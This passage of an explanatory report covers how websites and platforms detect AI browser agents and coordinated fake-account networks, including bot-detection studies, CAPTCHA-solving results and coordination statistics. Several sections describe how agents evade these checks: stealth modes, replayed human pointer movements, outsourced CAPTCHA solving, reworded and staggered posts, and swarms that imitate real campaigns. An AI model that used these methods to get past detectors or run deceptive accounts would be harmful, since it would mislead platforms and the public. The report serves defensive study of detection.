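Wang and colleagues also tested an existing defence from Cloudflare, a company that filters out unwanted traffic before it reaches websites. They switched on both of Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots and had the seven agents repeat their tasks. Only Manus was completely blocked, and the other six finished.

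Manus, the one agent successfully blocked, appears in Cloudflare's directory of bots that identify themselves, so the block probably relied on that identification and had little to do with the agent's behaviour. For some of the other agents, Cloudflare stopped requests from the AI company's servers but not the agent itself.

FP-Agent detected all seven agents, but it had an advantage over Cloudflare's free controls. The researchers had trained it on those agents at that website, while the free controls have to work on millions of sites without such preparation. Even so, a site owner who relied on the free controls would have missed most of these agents.

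Cloudflare has since introduced Precursor, a tool that tracks behaviour. Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026) announced its release to all customers on 13 July. *Introducing Precursor*, by Elmore and Wolters, explains that a script tracks pointer movement, typing rhythm and other activity throughout a visit. Many older checks happen only once, for example at login, and a bot that passes can then act freely. Precursor keeps adding evidence, and a bot can't erase the record by reloading the page.

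Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, report that Precursor made 206 million evaluations in 24 hours across more than 73,000 sites. They don't say how many were correct, so Precursor's accuracy can't be compared with that of the laboratory detectors.

The method records how every visitor types and moves, including the people it is meant to protect. Elmore and Wolters say that Precursor records the rhythm of typing but not which keys a person presses, and that Cloudflare doesn't link this data to user accounts or lasting profiles.

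### A million visits

Suppose a website receives 1,000,000 visits, and 1% of them come from agents. Its detector flags 95% of agent visits and wrongly flags 1% of human visits. It will flag 9,500 of the 10,000 agent visits and 9,900 of the 990,000 human visits, so more than half of the flagged visits will be human.

As with the proxy detectors, the outcome depends heavily on how common the target is. Here is the same agent detector on three sites with a million visits each:

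| Share of visits made by agents | Agents flagged | People flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

Laboratory scores can hide this problem. If researchers tested the same detector on equal numbers of agents and people, its F1 score for finding agents would be 0.97, compared with 0.65 on the site where agents make 1% of visits. Agents accounted for about 93% of the recordings in FP-Agent's data, so precision measured on that data is a poor guide to precision on a site where nearly everyone is human.

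The website would gain more from flagging fewer people by mistake than from catching the last few agents. If the detector caught every agent but still flagged 1% of people, only half of its flags would be correct. If it caught 95% of agents and flagged 0.1% of people, 91% of its flags would be correct. A test with 30 or 56 volunteers is far too small to confirm a 0.1% error rate.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of social network visits made by browser agents. The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots* reports Cloudflare's estimate that bots generate about 57% of web requests. That figure counts requests rather than visits and includes all bots, even crawlers that may request thousands of pages, so it can't be used as the share of agents among users who log in and post.

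The mistakes wouldn't be spread evenly either. If the detector flags someone because they use a screen reader, it will probably flag them on the next visit too. Waiting for several flags before acting would help with random errors, but it wouldn't protect someone whose normal behaviour the detector misclassifies every time.

### Honest agents and fake accounts run by hand

So far the question has been whether software or a person is operating the browser. A platform that wants to remove fake accounts has to find out whether the account is misleading people about who is behind it. The two questions divide visitors in different ways:

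| | Honest account | Fake account |
|---|---|---|
| **A person operates it** | A woman answers a question on a gardening forum | A hired worker poses as a local voter |
| **An agent operates it** | An assistant posts a reply that its owner asked for | An agent poses as a local voter |

A platform needs to know whether an account is deceptive (the columns of this table), but an agent detector only identifies whether an agent is operating it (the rows). Somebody appears to have pasted in the Kenyan tweets in Anthropic's report by hand, and if so, the tweets would probably have passed a test for agents. The assistant in the bottom left would fail the same test even though it deceives no one.

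In the example of a million visits, suppose for illustration that one in 20 of the 10,000 agent visits comes from a fake account, and that hired workers make another 5,000 visits through fake accounts. The detector flags 475 of the 500 deceptive agent visits, but only about 50 of the workers' visits, because the workers are people. Altogether it flags fewer than 10% of the visits from fake accounts, and about 97% of the visits it flags come from honest visitors.

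Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) takes a similar view. It says "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans" and argues that websites need to understand a visitor's intent and behaviour. Cloudflare sells products for this as well as for bot detection, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Lee's *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* gives the example of an account used from New York, London and San Francisco within five minutes, which is suspicious whether the visitors are people or programs.

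Lee and Elmore report that control often switches between a person and an agent during one session, as when a shopper browses and then leaves the checkout to an assistant. The operator of a fake-account network could divide the work similarly, with an agent looking after hundreds of accounts and a worker taking over when a conversation gets difficult. Even if a detector correctly identified the agent in one part of the visit and the person in another, the platform would still not know whether the account was genuine.

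Asking a visitor to prove it is an agent doesn't solve the problem either. Xu and Li designed reading-comprehension puzzles to admit agents while keeping out simple scripts, and eight language models answered 96.5% of them correctly. A fake account's agent could solve these puzzles as easily as an honest user's assistant, because both have a language model.

Knowing that an agent is operating an account can still help an investigation that has other evidence. If 300 accounts claim to belong to unconnected people, but all show the same rare combination of model and harness, they may have a common operator. The same match would be very weak evidence if the product were popular, because thousands of strangers could be using it with the same model.

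## Do those signals last when the operator tries to hide the agent?

Some signals have lasted so far. In tests published in 2026, researchers could still recognise agents that had stealth features or imitated human pointer movements. But each test covered only a few disguises, and much of the evidence came from the software that connects an agent to its browser. An operator can replace that software. In an older test of disguised bots, two commercial detectors each missed about half of the traffic.

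### Model, control software or machine?

A website records the combined effect of the model that chooses the actions, the software that carries them out in the browser, and the machine the browser runs on. An operator can replace any one of these separately, so how long a signal lasts depends on which one produces it.

The model affects which links an agent follows and how long it pauses. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that pauses were the most useful evidence for telling models apart. To check that they were recognising the models and not the servers, they ran three models on two kinds of server software. A classifier trained on one kind had an F1 score of 0.83 to 0.84 on the other, where random guessing would score about 0.33. Changing the server software affected the score much less than changing the harness, which had reduced it to the level of guessing. The researchers didn't vary the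 servers' hardware or location, which could also affect the pauses.

An agent's control software affects how clicks and keystrokes reach the page. Two of the six agents that Kang and colleagues tested filled in a form with almost no keystrokes, which the researchers attribute to how the agents' control software enters text. Many agents use the same few control programs, so one signal can reveal many products, but a single update could also remove the signal from all of them.

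Kang and colleagues noticed that one feature of the encrypted connection consistently split the six agents into two groups. They think the difference reflects the processor or cloud service, not the agent. If so, moving an agent to another computer could change the signal, and an honest person with a similar computer would produce it too.

### A signal from the control software

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* examines the control software in the most detail. The researchers recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude used Chrome through Playwright, a popular program for controlling browsers. Claude filled in forms, logged in to sites, searched and read. They compared these sessions with simulated sessions by older kinds of bot and with recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs.

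The researchers first trained four detectors on people and older bots only. Three of these misclassified 30% to 39% of the agents as people. The fourth caught every agent, but only because the agents happened to lack some of the activity that the simulated bots also lacked. When agents were added as a third category, the detectors identified all of them. A platform that sorts its visitors only into people and bots may therefore miss agents that it could catch if it trained its detector on examples of them.

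The researchers then disguised the agent's pointer movements and timing in four increasingly realistic ways, the last of which replayed movements recorded from real people. The detectors still caught all 1,274 disguised sessions. A physical mouse sends the browser a steady stream of small signals and Playwright doesn't, so making the pointer's path look more human made no difference. The paper reports 22,990 predictions with no missed agents, but that total counts each of 2,299 sessions ten times.

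To find out how little evidence a detector needs, the researchers tested every combination of up to five of 17 behavioural measures, 9,401 in all. Two measures, the rate of pointer signals and either of two click measures, were enough to catch every agent at every level of disguise. With one click measure, 99.4% of the sessions flagged as agents were agents, and with the other, all were. It took five measures to also separate people from older bots reliably.

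According to the paper, every combination also included seven yes-or-no details about the session, so a detector might need more than two measures in practice. One measure caught every agent on its own, but only by flagging everyone, and just a third of its flags were correct. The detectors didn't depend on a single trace, though, and still caught every agent when the researchers removed one of the two click measures from the full set.

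These results come from one model and one control program. The people in the recordings only used a mouse, whereas the agents also typed and scrolled. Removing the measures most affected by this difference didn't make the agents harder to detect. But the human recordings came from another project, so differences in recording methods may still have helped the detectors.

The researchers expect their detector to miss agents that operate a computer without this kind of control software, but they didn't test any. If agent makers adopt other methods, the signal could disappear even if no operator tries to hide the agent.

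### Six agents on protected websites

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested agents with the disguises their makers supply. They built a website with a simple form and made nine protected copies. The defences ranged from a file containing a request for bots to stay away to CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free tools, and two of the copies combined several defences. Six agents visited the sites, some from the researchers' laptops and others from the cloud. Five had to fill in the form, and the sixth only had to read a code shown on the page.

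Every open-source agent in the study had some kind of stealth mechanism. This doesn't necessarily show bad intent, because websites also block agents that work for honest users. But it means an operator may get a stealth mechanism without looking for one.

Two of the six agents got past the defences on all nine protected sites with at least one model. Stealth modes had mixed results. One agent failed on two sites without its stealth mode and on five with it, partly because that mode used IP addresses with a poor reputation. Another failed on four sites in its normal mode, five in one stealth mode and three in another.

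An agent can get past a defence and still be recognisable, because the defence may not check the evidence that would reveal it. Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier to classify visits as coming from a person, a particular agent or an older automation tool. They used 1,370 visits and set aside a fifth for testing. The classifier had no data on typing or pointer movement.

| Evidence | Visits classified correctly |
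|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | 45% |
| Internet address | 60% |
| Address and connection | 81% |
| Browser fingerprint | 93% |
| All three | 99% |

The classifier could recognise the cloud agents from their address and connection together, because each service ran its agents in much the same environment. To tell agents on the laptops from other visitors using those laptops, it also needed the browser fingerprint.

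The researchers made the human visits themselves, on the same two laptops that ran the local agents. The classifier therefore couldn't separate people from those agents by hardware alone, which was possible in FP-Agent. But a few researchers are a poor sample of the public, and the test visits came from the same four weeks and the same agents as the training visits, so the 99% result is for agents and disguises that were also in the training data.

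### Why a false fingerprint contradicts itself

Some of the stealth modes made agents easier to detect because they changed one detail of the browser and left another that didn't match. *FP-Inconsistent* (Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied this weakness on a much larger scale. The researchers bought traffic from 20 services that promised realistic visitors. They gave each service a different secret link to their website, so they knew which service had sent each visit. Over three months in 2023, they recorded 507,080 requests.

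Two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD, classified every request. The researchers then wrote rules to find contradictory details and applied those rules to the traffic the detectors had missed.

| Detector | Bot requests missed | Missed after checking for contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| DataDome | 44.6% | 23.1% |
| BotD | 52.9% | 29.1% |

The companies advertised accuracies of 99% and 99.5%. Those figures aren't directly comparable with the table, because the researchers bought traffic from sellers who promised to avoid detection. But the difference shows that a detector's advertised accuracy is a poor guide to how well it detects disguised visitors.

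The contradictions were often obvious. Real iPhones had 12 possible screen resolutions, but visitors claiming to use iPhones reported 83. One service sold visits from Europe, and more than 99% of its IP addresses matched that claim, but other location evidence from the browser matched in only 56% of cases. An operator who buys a local IP address may therefore still be using a browser that appears to be somewhere else.

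An operator can easily fake any single detail by reporting a value that many real devices have, but keeping the whole fingerprint consistent is harder because every false detail has to agree with the others. The researchers' software collected more than 30 details, and 30 details form 435 pairs. Many of those pairs combine unrelated details, but the operator usually doesn't know which pairs a website compares.

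The operator has to avoid every contradiction the website might check for, because the site needs to find only one. Venugopalan and colleagues compare this task to having to "tell a complex lie while keeping the story always straight". If a site makes 100 independent checks and a disguise has a 99% chance of passing each one, its chance of passing them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Real checks overlap, so the true chance would be higher, but it would still fall as the site added more checks.

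A website can also compare visits over time. In the study, comparing visits added less than one percentage point to what the rules caught within single visits, partly because a bot can delete the cookie that links one visit to the next. It could work better against fake accounts, because the login links each account's visits. An account that seems to use a different computer every day would be suspicious, although real users also own several devices and replace them.

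### When consistency checks fail

A consistency check can find a false fingerprint by looking for details that contradict each other, but it doesn't show whether the user is a real person. An agent running in an ordinary browser on an ordinary laptop may pass because all its details are true. An agent will also pass if the operator manages to copy every detail that the site checks from one real device.

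The check is therefore more useful against an operator who runs hundreds of accounts from one machine than against one who runs a single account. The large operator has to invent hundreds of consistent devices or pay for real ones. Either would raise the monthly cost of maintaining an account, which an agent does not reduce.

One of the 20 services in the study escaped detection more than 92% of the time, even after the researchers added their rules. It supplied only 382 requests, so it had little effect on the overall result. For an operator who buys from a service like that, its escape rate matters more than the average.

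Honest visitors can have contradictory fingerprints too. When the researchers invited students to the site, the rules wrongly flagged 3.2% of 2,206 requests. The researchers suspect that some students were experimenting with tools that change a browser's identity. The rules also flagged every visit from Tor, a browser designed to protect users' privacy.

The study is also an imperfect guide to AI agents because the bots it observed only had to load a page so that somebody could charge advertisers for the visit. Writing a post or keeping an account alive for months would have given a detector more evidence. The rules worked almost as well on requests the researchers had set aside, but those requests came from the same 20 services, so the test doesn't show how the rules would perform against a new one.

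### What happened to CAPTCHAs

Venugopalan and colleagues suggest that sites show flagged visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them, so that people flagged by mistake can continue. This depends on people being much better at the puzzles than agents, and that gap has shrunk.

In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) reported that people solved 93.3% of CAPTCHA puzzles across 20 modern types, while every AI agent did far worse. In December, *COGNITION* (2025) found that models could reliably solve puzzles that mainly required recognising objects, but a few other types remained effectively unsolvable.

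*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% of the standard puzzles, and the worst solved 9.4%. On harder versions of five types, the best score fell to 62%. The study then repeated eight of the types, this time also requiring the model's actions to be consistent with a valid way of solving the puzzle.

| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and valid actions |
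|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |

The models could often work out the answer without clicking or dragging in the way the test required, so checking those actions restored much of the puzzles' value, at least in this simulation. But these models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Fayolle and colleagues also found that three of their six agents could pass a commercial CAPTCHA that required a click.

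Allowing several attempts helps agents considerably. If a model has probability *p* of solving a puzzle and each attempt is independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

A model that solves 45% of puzzles would pass 83% of the time given three attempts. The true figure could be lower because a model may keep failing the same type of puzzle. A site can limit attempts, but that would also hurt people who make mistakes.

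If a site responds to flagged visits with a CAPTCHA, many of the agents that a good detector caught could easily get through. In the earlier example of a million visits, the detector flagged 9,500 agent visits and 9,900 human ones. If all of them received a CAPTCHA that agents solve 90% of the time and people 93.3% of the time, it would stop 950 agent visits and about 660 human ones. This is only a rough illustration, because the two rates come from different sets of puzzles. If agents solved 45%, the CAPTCHA would stop 5,225 agent visits.

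Even a puzzle that no agent could solve wouldn't keep out fake accounts. Fayolle and colleagues note that bot operators already pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. An operator using an agent could pay people to solve just the puzzles and still save most of the labour.

### Can detectors keep up with new disguises?

A disguise may work only until the detector is retrained on it. Lugoloobi and colleagues disguised the behaviour of agents that ran on four different models, and their classifier's F1 score for identifying the model fell from 0.92 to 0.44. When they retrained the classifier on the disguised agents, its score rose to 0.96. A classifier trained on both disguised and undisguised behaviour scored about 0.9 on each.

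This result covers only telling models apart, but retraining could also help tell agents from people. Retraining works only if the platform has examples it knows came from the disguised agent. If the agent runs on a private harness, the platform must first find the operation some other way, then train on those accounts.

*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) reports that an agent built to evade detection by combining disguises got past existing anti-bot defences 89% of the time in a test with 80 tasks. Kang and colleagues argue that an agent would have to disguise its connection, browser and behaviour together to escape their detector, but they left testing this to future work.

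Detectors can also become outdated when operators do nothing. Several of the tools that Fayolle and colleagues studied changed noticeably within four months. Kang and colleagues expect their classifier to get worse as agents change. They didn't test it on later versions of the agents, so its perfect score doesn't show how often a platform would have to retrain it.

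## What shows that many accounts belong to one operator?

The best evidence that one operator controls many accounts is a combination of links that would be unlikely between unrelated accounts, such as a shared device, close creation dates and payments to the same recipient. Similar wording or posting times are much weaker evidence, because a browser agent can easily vary both and real supporters of a cause often post the same thing at the same time.

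Links between accounts can expose a network whether agents, scripts or hired workers run it, even if each account would pass every test of whether a visitor is human.

### Turning accounts into a graph

Detecting coordination usually starts with a record of what each account did. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes the standard method, in which an analyst draws a graph connecting each account to its actions, such as sharing a particular link. The analyst then converts this into a graph of accounts alone, in which a line between two accounts means they behaved similarly.

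*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) points out that looking at which accounts follow each other may not be enough, because operators often want their campaigns to be covert. A thousand fake accounts can push the same story without any of them following another.

Suppose 10,000 accounts each post 50 links in a month, chosen at random from 10,000 links in circulation. Two accounts would share 0.25 links on average (50 × 50 ÷ 10,000). The chance that a particular pair shares ten is less than one in a trillion, so such a pair would deserve a closer look. Sharing three would be much weaker evidence. The chance is only about 0.2% for any one pair, but 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, so roughly 100,000 pairs would share three by chance.

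Real people don't choose links at random, and half of them may post the same front-page story. Analysts therefore give common actions less weight, often with a measure called inverse document frequency:

*weight = ln(all accounts ÷ accounts that took the action)*

A link that only five of the 10,000 accounts posted gets a weight of 7.6, which is 11 times the 0.69 given to a link that 5,000 of them posted.

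Analysts can also combine several kinds of similarity. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) compares users by the accounts they repost and by their hashtags, links, vocabulary and images. It builds a network for each kind of similarity, removes weak connections and merges the five networks. Its findings agree with earlier research showing that campaigns often use several subnetworks that barely overlap, presumably to avoid detection. An analyst who looked only at hashtags might find one subnetwork and miss the rest.

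Merging also spreads mistakes. If accounts A and B post the same rare image, and B and C post the same rare link, all three end up in one group even if A and C have nothing in common. A single false connection can attach a group of real users to a fake network.

A platform can build the same kind of graph from devices, internet addresses, phone numbers and payment cards. Outside researchers rarely see this data, so most of their work relies on public posts.

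### How much similarity is too much?

Similarity between accounts is evidence of coordination only if ordinary behaviour can't explain it. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) tested this by measuring, for each pair of accounts, how soon one acted after the other on the same item, such as a post or a hashtag. The researchers then generated 100 random versions of the timing, as if the two accounts had acted independently, and counted how often the random gaps were at least as short as the real ones.

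The result depends on how "independently" is defined. The researchers tried four definitions, called null models. The loosest assumes only that people act at some point during the period the data covers. Another preserves each account's daily routine, so two people who both post after dinner don't look coordinated. A third preserves each item's popularity over time, so people who react to a viral post at the same moment don't look coordinated.

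Iannucci and colleagues applied these models to 26 known information operations and seven kinds of action, including reposts, replies and hashtags. Their theory predicted easy detection in 84% of the resulting networks under the loosest model. The figure was only 36% under the model that allows for viral posts, because treating more behaviour as ordinary also makes more of the operation's activity look ordinary.

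The theory also shows why size matters. For fairly large groups, the signal needed for detection follows this rule:

*signal needed ∝ accounts in the population ÷ (accounts in the operation)²*

The signal here is how much an average pair of the operation's accounts differs from what chance would produce. Doubling the number of accounts cuts the signal needed for detection to a quarter, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of accounts. Small networks are therefore much harder to find by this method, which is a serious limitation because several of the influence networks that Meta reported in August had only a few dozen accounts.

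Combining evidence from several kinds of action should make an operation easier to detect. In theory, if an operation coordinates equally in several independent ways, the signal needed in each falls with the square root of the number of ways, so four ways would halve it. In practice the gain was smaller. The average pair of accounts had only 1.34 kinds of action in common, and different parts of an operation did different things.

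The researchers' best method had a median F1 score of 0.62 when it used reposts of the same post, and 0.40 across all seven kinds of action. They gave it the number of accounts to find, which made the task easier. The median score was at most 0.04 where the theory predicted that detection would be hard or impossible.

They found that dense clusters turn up almost everywhere. Under the model that preserves daily routines, detection was theoretically impossible in 51 networks. A search for dense groups still found a significantly denser group than chance would produce in 47 of them, but only 15 of the 51 groups matched the real operation better than a random selection would. A tight cluster in a network diagram is therefore not evidence of an operation until someone has compared it with ordinary users.

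Adding ordinary accounts as a control can overturn a conclusion. Iannucci and colleagues cite research by Pantè and others that did this and found no statistical evidence of the coordination between states that earlier studies had suggested.

### What exposed real networks

A graph of links and hashtags would have been nearly empty for the 575,000 dormant accounts from Pakistan, but Meta had evidence from their names and sign-up. The Hindi names were implausible, and some were unpronounceable strings of repeated consonants. A script had created the accounts in bursts, and their registration details differed from those of ordinary users.

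The names were careless, and a language model could easily have supplied better ones. The registration patterns may be harder to avoid, because an operator who wants half a million accounts must either create them quickly or wait much longer for them. Meta doesn't say how much each kind of evidence contributed.

Many of the accounts in the gift-card fraud, which involved more than 500,000 accounts and Pages, shared a few devices, and the core of the network led to individuals in Nigeria. The posts revealed little about who ran the accounts. They used AI-generated pictures, celebrities and emotional religious or political messages to attract comments in Facebook Groups. People often took them for ordinary junk, so they may never have reported them.

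The posts also contained coded strings, which Meta believes the operators used to track their campaigns, as legitimate advertisers do. An operator who runs half a million accounts needs to know which posts bring in victims. Such strings can also help investigators track the network.

Anthropic had several kinds of evidence against the French agency that ran about 70 false news sites. The agency registered the domains within ten weeks in mid-2025 and used a single hosting deployment for all the sites. It paired each site with an X account, and at least 250 other accounts commented on those accounts' posts. Most of the commenting accounts were created in June and July 2025, around the same time as the sites.

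On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, all within three minutes. The agency had adjusted the tone for different regions.

Each of these links could have an innocent explanation by itself. One hosting company may serve thousands of unrelated sites, and many newspapers publish the same agency report within minutes. All the links together are much harder to explain innocently. Anthropic could also see that the writing for all these sites came through one customer's account, which is evidence a social network would lack.

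Shared timing can also link accounts that have looked separate for months. A Russian network aimed at Hungary created some of its Pages well before its campaign and filled them with legitimate news. Just before the campaign began, it renamed them all at once. Meta doesn't say whether the simultaneous renaming exposed them.

Two Iranian networks took more care over their equipment. One had 34 accounts on Facebook and Instagram and posed as researchers, nurses and women's rights advocates, mainly for audiences in Nigeria and South Africa. It used proxies and "clean" devices to reduce the overlap between its accounts. The other targeted Azerbaijan and kept separate devices and staff for each of its media brands.

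Meta found both networks but didn't reveal which signal exposed them, so neither case proves that a particular method works against careful operators. Both networks used fake accounts to make their own posts look popular. Clean devices can't hide the link between those accounts and the posts, because the accounts have to act on the posts to promote them.

The operation linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran had even fewer visible connections. Its users didn't share account infrastructure or show obvious signs of working together. Anthropic connected them because they used the same agent platform and every workspace contained the same operating instructions. A social network would have seen only the resulting posts, so an AI company may sometimes hold the best evidence of coordination.

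Several investigations began with a tip. A partner gave Meta a few advertising accounts, which led it to a network of more than 10,000 accounts and other assets that targeted older Americans with false offers of government benefits. In another case, email addresses from a centre that fights elder fraud led to more than 2,000 accounts.

Starting from a known account greatly narrows the search. In the example with 10,000 accounts, an investigator would have 9,999 pairs to check instead of 50 million. Only about 20 accounts would share three links with the known one by chance, few enough to examine by hand.

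### Can agents avoid looking alike?

Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to escape tests for similarity by varying their wording and timing. Copying used to be the easiest way to run a thousand accounts, but a language model can write a thousand different posts with little more effort. Each agent in the "swarms" they describe could adapt to its own surroundings and only occasionally synchronise with a central controller. They also expect attackers to train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots campaigns.

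*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) goes further and calls such manipulation "fundamentally difficult to detect". Two of its four reasons are that agents are persistent and that they are hard to distinguish from people. In its simulations, coordinated agents shift simulated beliefs, but this doesn't show that they can evade a detector.

Meta disagrees, at least for now. It says that behavioural and technical signals are hard to hide completely, even with AI, and that operators can't automate the real-world infrastructure and organisation they need. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the swarm argument is mainly about what accounts post and when, while Meta can also see devices, registrations and advertising payments.

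In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested the part of the argument about wording and timing. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, mostly from the period around the 2025 war between Iran and Israel, and inserted AI-written campaigns among the messages. They therefore knew exactly which channels belonged to each campaign, something investigators of real operations almost never know.

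Each campaign had five, ten or 20 invented channels that imitated the style of real ones. Each channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four that pushed a fictional story. Across the 20 versions of the experiment, the channels all copied the same text, each wrote their own paraphrase, or were split evenly between Russian and English. In some campaigns the channels posted almost simultaneously, and in others they spread their posts over several hours.

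The researchers tried five kinds of detector, looking for identical text, common links, synchronised posting, overlapping phrases and similar meaning. The first three failed once a campaign reworded its posts, dropped its links or staggered its timing. This supports Schroeder and colleagues, since an agent can easily make all three changes.

The detector that compared meaning did better, because a campaign can reword its posts but still has to repeat its point. It could match a post with its translation, and it found the loud campaigns even when they used two languages. It missed the quiet campaigns, in which the channels made their point less often.

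However, an operator who has each account post less often needs more accounts to publish the same number of posts, which costs more. In the earlier invented example, an agent-run account cost $4 a month, so ten accounts that each push a story four times a day would cost $40 a month. If each account mentions the story only once a day, the operator needs 40 accounts, which would cost $160 a month.

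The experiment used only public messages, so it doesn't test Meta's claim about devices and other technical evidence. A platform that combined the messages with technical evidence might have found some of the quiet campaigns.

Schroeder and colleagues suggest testing detectors on simulated networks, because defenders can't see how a real swarm makes decisions. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tried this with a simulated version of Telegram in which language models played the ordinary channels, and all five detectors failed. The simulated channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, so the campaigns no longer stood out. Anyone relying on the simulation alone would have concluded that even conspicuous campaigns were undetectable.

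Larger simulations don't necessarily test detection. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated influence campaigns on a social network with 10,000 ordinary users and 1,000 agents working for the campaign. A hidden manager gave the agents private guidance. For each of two main designs, the researchers ran 13 pairs of simulations, with one run in each pair including the campaign and the other omitting it. They also completed one run with 100,000 ordinary users.

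The campaigns moved the simulated users' views in the intended direction by 0.13 to 0.34 points on a ten-point scale. Olejnik and colleagues state that these figures don't estimate real-world persuasion. They didn't test a detector. Their "coordinated posting score" was 1.000 in both designs, but they report it only for runs that contained a campaign. Without a score for ordinary users, it can't show whether the campaign accounts could have been told apart from them.

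Agents may also coordinate without a manager. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) models information operations as networks of such agents. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that autonomous agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without human direction. An investigator might then find no chain of commands to trace, but agents that behave like earlier campaigns also produce the patterns that existing detectors are designed to find.

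Agents outside the laboratory have left some obvious patterns. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found at least one sign of coordination, such as duplicate posts, similar names or closely matched timing, in 3,734 of 27,270 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In the largest case, 136 agents posted the same command to create a cryptocurrency token, 2,411 times in total.

These agents probably had little reason to hide, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a covert operator would do. The case also doesn't prove common control, because strangers who all wanted the token would have had to send the same command.

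### Which links are expensive to change?

Wording and timing are the easiest links between accounts for an operator to vary, while links that depend on the campaign's budget or purpose are harder to remove. Nearly all of these links can also occur between the accounts of innocent people.

| Link between accounts | How hard it is to vary | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Cheap, because a model can rewrite every post | Supporters repeat a slogan |
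| Timing | Usually cheap, but harder before an election or another deadline | People react to the same news |
| Creation dates | Requires planning or buying older accounts | A news event attracts new users |
| Devices, addresses and hosting | Each separate one costs money or effort | A family, an office or a hosting company |
| Payments and advertising | Requires separate payers or recipients | One agency works for several clients |
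| Target or message | Can't change much without giving up the aim | People belong to a real movement |

A network of about 5,000 Instagram accounts shows why payment is a useful link between accounts. Operators based mainly in Uganda posed as charities and animal rescuers, and sometimes posted the same animals on many accounts. They relied on distressing videos to spread on their own, so the accounts generated few of the follows and messages that platforms normally analyse. But every account had to direct donors to a payment service. Meta now looks for donation requests and links to outside payment sites alongside signs of coordination.

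Fraudsters can easily reword an appeal, but they still need someone to receive the money, and a shared recipient can link their accounts. Using many recipients would make that link less obvious, but it would also add work to collecting the money, the part of fraud that operators have found hardest to automate.

Influence campaigns usually don't collect money from their audience, but many spend it, and their spending can link them to each other. The network from France and Spain used the same advertising material at the same time as other known Russian operations. The people behind Doppelganger hired the same contractor as ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation that ran a separate campaign. Reusing material and suppliers saves money, so an operator who avoided these links would lose some of the savings that agents provide.

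A common message is the hardest link for a single campaign to remove, but it is an unreliable way to identify a company that works for several clients. The French agency's sites took different political sides depending on who was paying, so searching for sites with the same opinions would have split the network into seemingly unrelated groups. The hosting and registration dates linked the sites.

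A shared message is the weakest evidence of deception, because honest supporters of a cause post it too. The best case against a network therefore combines a common purpose with something real supporters would rarely share, such as one device that controls the accounts of hundreds of supposedly unrelated people.

### When the movement is real

A real event can make thousands of independent people behave alike. On 13 June 2025, the first day of the war between Iran and Israel, the Telegram channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected posted 10,201 messages about the region's conflicts, about ten times the usual number for that summer. Quick forwarding is also normal on Telegram. In the same data, one in ten messages forwarded from one channel in the group to another appeared within about two minutes of the original. A detector that treats simultaneous posting as suspicious would therefore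 flag many innocent channels.

Some real movements also coordinate deliberately. A trade union may email its members a message to post at noon, and hundreds of them may copy it word for word. Their accounts would look more alike than those of a careful swarm, even though each one belongs to a real person who agrees with the message.

The line between one operator's accounts and independent ones is less clear when real people post material that a central organiser has produced with AI, which Olejnik and colleagues call "cyborg propaganda". A detector could correctly identify such a campaign, but the accounts would still belong to the people posting from them, so a platform that removed them as fakes would be misclassifying them.

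In the Telegram experiment, the detector that compared meaning also raised false alarms more often for some political perspectives than for others. A platform that acted on these alarms automatically could unintentionally silence one side more than the other. An average error rate would not show this, so platforms need to check errors separately for different political groups and languages.

A wrong decision about a network can affect hundreds of people at once. When Iannucci and colleagues combined all seven kinds of action, typically no more than 22% of the accounts their best method selected belonged to the known operation, and under one null model only 4% did. Removing all the selected accounts would have punished mostly ordinary users.

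Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour and to provide a way to correct mistakes. An appeal would help the union members more than a better similarity score, because they can show that they are separate people. But operators could also use the appeal to invent more evidence for their fake identities.

### The networks nobody found

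Researchers usually test detectors on networks that platforms have already removed. Antonakaki and Ioannidis point out that the record of these networks is incomplete and biased towards what platforms can already detect. A new detector may therefore score well because it finds the same kind of network as earlier detectors did.

The 26 operations in the statistical study show signs of this bias. The loosest null models, which treat almost any closely timed activity as suspicious, were best at recovering the known accounts. Iannucci and colleagues conclude that these accounts didn't blend in with other users' normal activity patterns. They suggest that the platform's detection methods may partly explain this. Operations that did blend in may never have entered the data.

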